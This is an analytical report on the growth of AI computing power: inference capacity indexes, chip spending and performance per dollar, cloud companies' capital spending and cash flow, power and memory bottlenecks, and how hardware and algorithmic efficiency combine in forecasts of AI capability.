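Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. This reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between GPUs, since a token's experts may be on different ones. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* explains that any delay leaves GPUs idle, waiting for data. In the benchmarks the consultancy compared, eight-GPU systems from both NVIDIA and AMD hit a "scaling ceiling" when they ran DeepSeek-R1 on more than one machine. NVIDIA's newer GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs with fast links, which raises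 that ceiling.

Agents add to the load because they hold long conversations and call the model many times. SemiAnalysis calls serving them "inherently a systems problem". Software should send each new request to the machine that already holds the conversation's cache, or move the cache to the machine that will handle the request. When GPU memory is full, caches go to the server's main memory or to disk. Tech Times cites this overflow as another reason demand is rising for CPUs, which manage main memory.

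### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Rated speed doesn't reflect most of these limits, so Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index, which Li (2026) sets out in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how many requests from agents a chip could serve at the same time. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, for each request, the model has a context of 262,000 tokens already in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones.

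The index models this workload instead of averaging datasheet numbers, so each hardware feature's weight depends on how much it limits the workload. Memory size and bandwidth, links between chips and support for low-precision numbers all affect the result. Memory matters a lot because the workload caches so much text. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, although a Blackwell chip counts as only about 2.5 H100e in rated speed.

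In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all chips sold to serve AI agents, or agent-serving capacity, grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, agent-serving capacity doubles about every five and a half months.

The gap comes mainly from the arrival of Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 made up 50% of rated compute but 73% of agentic inference capacity. They therefore provided 2.7 times as much capacity per unit of rated compute as the other chips (73 ÷ 27). Google's seventh-generation TPU supplied about 14% of the capacity.

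The interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind the makers sold, but not about whether the workload model is right. The index also ignores differences in software. When Epoch AI checked the index against real use with Kimi K3, a large Chinese AI model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

If every chip delivered half its predicted performance, the growth rate would stay the same. The worst case for the finding is that only Blackwell chips fell short by half. The stock in mid-2026 would then have 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27, or 63.5%, of its estimated capacity, and growth would be at least 2.9-fold, still slightly faster than the growth in rated compute.

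Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the stock's 4.6-fold growth should fall towards that rate. The next generation of hardware also brings a smaller increase by the index, with NVIDIA's coming VR200 having about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, compared with the eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

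The index covers only the model's part of an agent's work. If the CPUs that run the agent's tools do not keep up, the number of agents that data centres can run will grow less than 4.6-fold. Capacity could also grow and still fall short of demand. In a separate analysis based on serving the model Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI concluded that a compute shortage was probably near, particularly for agents with long contexts, and that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models.

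### Is FLOP/s still a fair unit?

Some critics argue that FLOP/s no longer allows a fair comparison even among AI chips. Their simplest example is the H200, whose FLOP/s rating doesn't reflect an advantage that customers pay for. FLOP/s is an even poorer measure of chips with unusual designs. Groq's LPU, an inference chip, keeps its data in memory built into the processor and can move it at 150 terabytes per second, about 19 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200. Which chip runs a language model best also depends on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests in a batch.

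Usable compute can rise without new hardware. One method splits inference between two groups of GPUs. One group processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the other generates the answer, which depends more on memory. Each group can then be tailored to its task, which raises utilisation without changing the total FLOP/s.

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown about 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for rated speed since 2022, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same years. US export controls already use both memory bandwidth and a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bits in its number format. The H100 gets almost the same score at 8 and 16 bits.

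Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has dropped FLOP/s as a measure. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of power while keeping each one fast enough. Artificial Analysis says this is the number buyers need. NVIDIA claims that on this test, the GB300 NVL72 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

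That is far from the eightfold advantage in Epoch AI's index, partly because the two tests measure different things. Epoch AI compares single GPUs, while NVIDIA's figure is a manufacturer's best case per unit of power. The benchmark's requests also average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the context in Epoch AI's workload. A measure based on a specific workload is more realistic for that workload, but its results don't carry over to other workloads and can go out of date as people use AI differently.

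FLOP/s is useful because it depends only on the chip, and it is good enough to track large changes among similar chips. The stock of accelerators grew from about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 to about 33 million in mid-2026, a 21-fold rise, or about 3.3-fold a year. If each unit of rated compute had also become twice as useful over that time, the growth would have been about 4.4-fold a year. At either rate, accelerator compute was more than doubling each year.

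This defence is strongest for training, where well-run projects get a fairly steady share of the rated speed. It is weaker for inference over a single year, as the gap between 2.6 and 4.6 shows. It is weakest for a total that includes CPUs, because the growth factor then depends heavily on the number format, and no format reflects the work CPUs do for agents.

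## What drives the growth, and what could slow it?

The amount of accelerator compute added each year grows because companies spend more on chips and each dollar buys more computing power. Rising spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth since 2024, and it could stop more suddenly than the gains in computing power per dollar. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, new compute will double every year only while spending rises by more than about a third a year. Shortages of money, electricity, memory or chip factories could each keep growth below that rate.

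### Spending and performance per dollar

New compute is the money spent on chips multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys, so the growth factors also multiply:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. New compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so real spending must have grown about 1.68-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). Spending growth alone would double new compute every 16 months, while gains in performance per dollar alone would double it about every 21 months.

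These averages hide a change in what drove the growth. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly spending estimates, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× |

In 2024 most of the growth came from spending. In 2025 better chips contributed more than spending did.

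The two growth factors for 2025 multiply to 3.1, but Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents grew only 2.7-fold that year, probably because the two calculations rate chips in different number formats. To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, and it seems to have rated NVIDIA's GB300 at 4 bits. Chips are usually twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but the GB300 is about three times as fast. Rating it at 8 bits, the format used for H100-equivalents, lowers the product to 2.7. It also lowers the growth in performance per dollar since 2023 from 1.49-fold to about 1.40-fold a year.

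### Capital spending and NVIDIA's revenue

Chip spending would have to grow by about 72% a year in dollars not adjusted for inflation, the form in which companies report their spending. According to Epoch AI, capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, has been growing at nearly the same rate, about 70% a year, at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. NVIDIA's AI sales also settled at about 70% annual growth after their jump in 2023. Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's data-centre revenue at $47.5 billion in the financial year to January 2024, $115.3 billion in the next year, and $131.4 billion in the following three quarters.

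The dollar amounts differ much more than the growth rates because they cover different things. Spending on chips was $196 billion in 2025, while IDC put spending on AI infrastructure at $318 billion, as quoted in *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter. Epoch AI's chip prices exclude the rest of the server, the network and the building. Capital spending also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the share of capital spending directly tied to AI at roughly 75%.

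Capital spending has sped up in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year before (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If spending on chips had also risen by 84% and performance per dollar had improved at its usual rate, new compute would have grown about 2.7-fold, but the rough estimate for the year to mid-2026 was only 2.2-fold.

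The periods don't match exactly, but there are other reasons for a gap. Companies pay for buildings and power equipment well before the chips arrive. Performance per dollar also rose only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, because most buyers had already switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

### Why chips improve in steps

NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar.

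Computing power is growing partly because smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more arithmetic units into the same area. NVIDIA's Rubin generation moves from a 4-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one, which fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area. Chip design has also helped. NVIDIA has given more of each chip to Tensor Cores and now joins two large pieces of silicon in one Blackwell package.

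Lower-precision number formats also increase speed, but the 1.49-fold rate leaves out most of this gain. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, which cancels out the usual doubling of speed when the bits halve. Without that multiplication, the GB300 at 4 bits is about 800 times as fast as the P100 at 16 bits. Epoch AI found that developers took three to four years to adopt new formats widely.

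Average performance per dollar will also rise if more companies switch to chips of their own design, even if no chip gets better. Google's sixth-generation TPU delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, based on what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU and an H100 price that includes NVIDIA's large profit margin.

A chip's rated speed does not change after launch and its price usually falls slowly, so average performance per dollar rises mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. From 2023 to mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. Blackwell chips then went from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and performance per dollar grew at a rate that would roughly double it each year. Epoch AI slightly exaggerates the jumps between generations because it keeps most chips at one price, which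 misses any later discounts.

### The 34% threshold

If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending has to rise by about 34% a year after inflation (2 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.34) for new compute to double, or about 38% in ordinary dollars. This threshold depends a good deal on how fast chips improve.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Basis | Real spending growth needed to double new compute |
|---|---|---|
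| 1.06 | 2023 to mid-2024 | 89% |
| 1.30 | Epoch AI's figure for the longer run | 54% |
| 1.36 | Low end of the 90% interval since 2023 | 47% |
| 1.40 | Since 2023, with the GB300 rated at 8 bits | 43% |
| 1.49 | Since 2023 | 34% |
| 1.66 | High end of the 90% interval | 20% |

The thresholds of 43% and 54% matter as much as the 34%. The series since 2023 ends just after Blackwell took over the market, so the fitted rate includes a full step up but not the flat period that may follow.

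Spending in 2026 is far above all of these thresholds except the one for 2023 to mid-2024. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending will reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be roughly 55% more than in 2026, enough for new compute to grow about 2.2-fold if chips improve at their usual rate.

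IDC's forecast is lower, with AI infrastructure spending passing $1 trillion by 2029. That is growth of about 33% a year from 2025, slightly too little for computing power to double every year. Forecasts of this spending have tended to be too low, though. Wall Street's average estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Cash flow and borrowing

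Until 2026 the five large cloud companies could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before any investment. That cash flow has been growing by only about 23% a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected from past trends that the companies' combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The projected date ranged from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on the start date used for the cash-flow trend.

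The crossing happened on schedule. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates it to the second quarter for the five companies combined. For the third quarter, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives each company's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending).

| Company | When spending would overtake cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
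|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet and Meta began spending more cash than they brought in earlier than their trends implied. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it brought in during the second quarter, its first shortfall as a public company. Amazon's shortfall may shrink at the end of the year, when it takes in much of its cash. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' combined cash flow of $498 billion still just covered their $496.7 billion of investment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish financial site.

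The companies are still very profitable, so none of this forces them to stop, but they have to pay for further growth with savings, loans or new shares. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. FactSet (2026) also describes a turn to share sales and large leases.

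AI developers with much smaller incomes have been able to borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the plan. For the chips, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company set up to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

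The interest rates indicate how lenders see the risk. They accepted 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support and that is repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

That seems right for 2027, but the case is weaker evidence for later years because Broadcom's income depends on AI spending. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as Broadcom's sales dropped and the chips held as collateral lost value.

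Bank of America expects the cloud companies to spend about $163 billion more than their cash flow in 2027, which is within the range of what they already borrow. If capital spending then grew by 38% a year, just enough for new compute to double, while cash flow kept growing by 23%, the shortfall would be about $375 billion in 2028 and $700 billion in 2029. Borrowing would therefore become a serious limit on growth around 2028 or 2029 unless AI brought in cash much faster.

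### Electric power and grid connections

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt of new capacity takes about two years to build and can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by NVIDIA's Jensen Huang cited in The Information.

Land is easier to find than a connection to the grid. Before a data centre can open, its developer needs permits, electrical equipment and an agreement with the local grid operator. Anthropic has spread its data centres over five projects with different developers, partly so that several sites can go through these steps at the same time.

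Power might limit growth, and the amount needed can be roughly calculated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 ran about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the roughly 20 million H100e sold in the year to mid-2026 would need about 22 gigawatts. The United States would need about 16 gigawatts of that if it receives 72% of this compute, which is its share since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

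Demand for electricity grows more slowly than computing power. At the largest sites, computing power has doubled every seven months and electrical capacity every ten, which implies that each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing power every year. If the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the electricity it needs grows about 1.75-fold. The United States would then need about 28 gigawatts for the chips sold in the year to mid-2027 and about 49 gigawatts for those sold the following year.

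Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that power will not be a problem in the United States. A summary of his interview, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, says the country can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. If that figure is right and does not rise, power would start to limit growth in 2027 or 2028, contrary to his conclusion. He would be right if the yearly additions also grew quickly, or if companies put more of their chips abroad. The calculation may also overstate how much power is needed, because the 1.1 kilowatts per H100e reflects OpenAI's older chips as well as its newest ones.

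Microsoft has already lowered its expected capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports. The company did not say whether power, construction or equipment caused the delays, so this is only weak evidence of a power shortage.

### Memory, packaging and chip fabrication

Making an accelerator requires three main things. A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips that supply the die with data. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for the data to move quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

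NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They can therefore gain little more packaging or memory by outbidding other buyers. Their chip output can grow only as fast as world production of these components, unless they use less of them per chip.

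Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which manufacturers make many chips at once.) The added capacity eased the shortage, and the four companies' share of packaging fell to about 80–85%.

Memory then became the main limit and should remain so through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three memory suppliers are effectively sold out. US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, which freed some of the memory used in American chips in 2025, but that was a one-time gain. Newer chips also need more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

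Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of a chip's components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. But the four companies' components cost about $52 billion in 2025, only about a quarter of what buyers spent on AI chips, so memory was around a sixth of the purchase price. If memory prices rose by half, chip prices would need to rise by only about 8% to cover the increase. The memory shortage matters mainly because it limits how many chips companies can make. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, but these take time to build, which is one reason to expect the shortage to last.

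Chip fabrication has limited growth less, because phones and personal computers still use most of the supply of advanced logic chips, and AI companies can usually outbid other buyers. If AI companies needed 1.68 times as many wafers each year, in line with the growth in their spending, and total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 34% in 2027 and 96% in 2029. New factories would delay a shortage, but Rubin's move to 3-nanometre production could bring one sooner, because many more AI chips would then compete for the newest part of TSMC's capacity.

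### Growth through 2030 or a slowdown?

Epoch AI says in *Trends in AI* that the growth in training compute, training costs and data-centre power appears set to continue through 2030. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, it also examined the possible bottlenecks to scaling up training and found that each could probably be overcome. Both conclusions are about training runs, which can keep growing for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips.

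Company plans also support continued growth. Alphabet expects capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, and SpaceX plans to raise its capital spending from $88 billion to $278 billion. Broadcom and the investment firms behind Anthropic's chip loans want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028.

The main argument for a slowdown is the cost. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total annual capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table extends that estimate to 2030 in constant dollars, assuming that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and the world economy grows 3% a year.

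| Real spending growth per year | Growth in new compute per year | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.49× | $1 trillion | Under 1% |
| 34% | 2.0× | $3.2 trillion | About 2.5% |
| 68% | 2.5× | $7.9 trillion | About 6% |

Growing AI computing power 2.5-fold every year until 2030, as it grows now, would take about 6% of world economic output. Companies would pay that much only if AI were already adding a great deal to the economy. Doubling computing power every year would cost much less, but spending would still more than triple from today's level.

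Longer lead times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Investors who are unsure of their returns will want to see how one generation of products sells before they pay for the next. Gigawatt sites take two years to build, which suggests that this delay has been manageable so far, but continued growth will require larger sites.

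*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that once funding can't grow any further, computing power would grow only through better hardware, at 1.4-fold a year. It calculates that the largest training systems could become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years at the slower rate.

The two sides disagree mainly about how long spending can keep growing, since their rates for the chips themselves, 1.4 and 1.49, are close. The case for growth is stronger for 2027, because companies have announced their plans and lenders are willing to lend, but the case for a slowdown is stronger by the end of the decade, when even a yearly doubling would need trillions of dollars a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year through 2030 looks unlikely unless AI revenue rises enough to pay for most of it.

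There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant. Several quarters of Rubin sales data would show whether performance per dollar steps up again.

Capital spending plans for 2027 and 2028 will give an early sign of whether computing power can keep doubling every year. Spending growth below about 38%, in ordinary dollars, would put that in doubt. If spending slows, chip rental prices would help to explain why. Rising prices would mean that customers still want more computing power than suppliers can deliver, so growth could recover once memory makers and power companies catch up. If prices fell instead, it would mean that demand had weakened, and new factories would not restore growth.

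## How is compute growth turned into a forecast of AI capability?

Forecasters estimate how much computing power one developer can use to train a model, multiply it by gains in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", and then judge what a model trained with that much could do. Hardware growth is the best measured of these inputs. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains run from 3-fold to 16-fold a year, and the step from effective compute to capability depends largely on judgement. Replacing the accelerators' growth factor of 2.5 with a factor of 2.0 for CPUs and accelerators combined delays a three-year forecast by only three to five months.

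### From the world's chips to one training run

The chain is a product of several terms:

training compute = world compute stock × developer's share × part used for the run × utilisation × length of the run

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the H100e that were running. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its compute grew roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third.

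| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million H100e | The electrical capacity it disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | One site with 500,000, and an OpenAI memo on Anthropic's capacity |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Two large sites in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half goes to its cloud business |
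| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, video or biology. Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual data. They leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the cloud companies' own customers. Including those chips might add about 25% to each developer's total. Shares can change quickly without any new chips, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1.

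A developer then has to divide its chips between training, experiments and serving users. Developers seldom publish this split, so forecasters mostly assume one. AI 2027, for example, projected that a leading company would come to use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for generating training data.

If OpenAI had put 20% of its 1.7 million H100e into a single training run at the end of 2025, the run would have used 340,000 H100e. Over 100 days at 40% of the H100's 16-bit rating, it would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The 20% and the 100 days are assumptions, and doubling either would double the result.

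### Growth in frontier training compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of data up to May 2024 shows how much such growth rates depend on which models and years are included.

| Models | Period | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
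| The ten largest at any time | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| The ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| The ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Epoch AI left the two AlphaGo systems out of the third row because those systems used most of their compute to simulate games of Go. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that growth slowed around 2018 because researchers had until then been running small experiments on hardware that could do much more, while experiments beyond a certain size needed large, purpose-built clusters.

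Epoch AI checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Fourfold growth a year would give 1 × 10²⁵ operations by the release of GPT-4, and fivefold would give 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4's training is estimated to have used 2 × 10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. With only the earlier data, Epoch AI would have chosen a rate between threefold and sevenfold a year. The trend is also less certain after early 2025, since developers have disclosed little about how they trained their latest models.

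### Why the largest run cannot keep outgrowing the world's compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year while new compute grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year. A share that starts at 1% would reach 16% after four years and 100% after about 6.6. In the OpenAI example, the run used about 0.6% of the arithmetic that all the running chips could have done in a year at the same utilisation. Starting from that share, the largest run would need all of the world's computing power after about 7.4 years.

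The practical limit comes much sooner, because nobody can put all the world's chips into one run. Suppose a leading developer had a quarter of the world's compute and used 40% of it on one run for nine months. Even under these generous assumptions, the run would use only 7.5% of the computation the world's chips could do in a year (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.75). If the largest run's share doubled every year from 0.6% at the end of 2025, it would reach that limit in the second half of 2029.

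Part of the fivefold growth has come from longer runs rather than more or faster chips. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so the computing power in use at any moment has grown only about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). A developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated hardware and methods, and Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to increase the computing power in use fivefold a year to keep up the same pace.

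Epoch AI gives a similar calculation for whole companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and their share of it grows because their compute increases a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's total, whatever limits the supply of chips. Training compute would then grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 30 months instead of 17.

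### How fast do algorithms improve?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from its newsletter, compares estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) all used models' training compute, benchmark scores and release dates. They used two main methods.

The catch-up method measures how much less compute each later model needed to reach a given level of capability. If one model reached that level with 10²⁵ operations and another reached it six months later with 2.5 × 10²⁴, the compute required fell fourfold in half a year, which is equivalent to 16-fold in a year.

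The other method fits an equation in which capability depends on both compute and release date. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, while a model released a year later with the same compute scores 5 points higher. A year of better software is then worth half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.2-fold. (These numbers are invented.)

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Interval | Main method |
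|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | Fitted equation |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | Fitted equation |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) | Fitted equation |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20-fold | Catch-up |

Ho and colleagues also tried two other methods in 2025, which gave 10-fold and 20-fold. The essay estimates about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and says that the evidence "looks pretty shoddy".

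Catch-up rates can be absurdly high when only a few models are available. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that pace would be a gain of about 240 million-fold. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, implies a more ordinary gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

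Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so this gain does not show that distillation would have produced a model better than BERT. A forecast of how soon others can match today's best model might reasonably use the 16-fold rate, but the rate for improving on the best model is probably lower.

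The fitted equations have a different weakness. The essay's author admits that their earlier paper assumed all developers had equally good software at any one time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the measured rate up to nine times slower or substantially faster. None of the four estimates fully covers post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant or agent, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

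The term "algorithmic efficiency" may be misleading. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have grown about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs have much in common. The essay suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, including text that other models generated for training. This matters for forecasts because data may not keep improving at the same rate as algorithms.

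### What if the gains depend on scale?

Multiplying hardware growth by efficiency growth makes sense only if the two are independent. The main evidence that they are not comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI discusses at length. The researchers trained small models with two designs, the transformer used in today's language models and the older LSTM, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same result.

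The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 6.3-fold with 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total efficiency gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from switching to transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

In those two measurements, a 30-fold increase in compute raised the transformer's advantage about 4.1-fold. If that relationship held at larger sizes, the advantage would almost double each year for a developer whose training compute grew fivefold a year, even without new algorithms. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the advantage would rise about 1.5-fold. Slower hardware growth would therefore also slow the measured gains from algorithms, and a forecast that lowered only the hardware growth rate would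 still predict progress that was too fast.

There is little evidence for this. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. At that scale the method gives a gain of only 2.23-fold a year, lower than all four estimates above, partly because the experiments did not test better data or post-training. According to the essay, models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does.

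Experiments are a second link between hardware and algorithms. Researchers need compute to test ideas, including at large scale, because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiments drive algorithmic progress and concludes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute.

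### Effective compute after three years

If hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. Over three years that is 7.5³, or about 420-fold. With 6-fold efficiency gains, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and about 3,400-fold over three years. The table treats the two rates as independent.

| Growth in physical compute per year | What it describes | Three-year total with 3-fold efficiency gains | With 6-fold gains |
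|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Accelerators, servers and consumer graphics, on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 74 | 590 |
| 2.0 | Accelerators and servers, on the same arithmetic | 220 | 1,700 |
| 2.5 | New accelerator compute | 420 | 3,400 |
| 5.0 | Frontier training compute | 3,400 | 27,000 |

Slowing hardware growth from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold a year roughly halves the three-year total, while raising annual efficiency gains from 3-fold to 6-fold multiplies it by eight. With the slower hardware, effective compute would grow 420-fold about four and a half months later if efficiency gains are 3-fold, or 3,400-fold about three months later if they are 6-fold. The widest combined series, in which hardware grows 1.4-fold a year, makes more difference. With 3-fold efficiency gains, effective compute then takes about 14 months longer to grow 420-fold than it does with 2.5-fold hardware growth.

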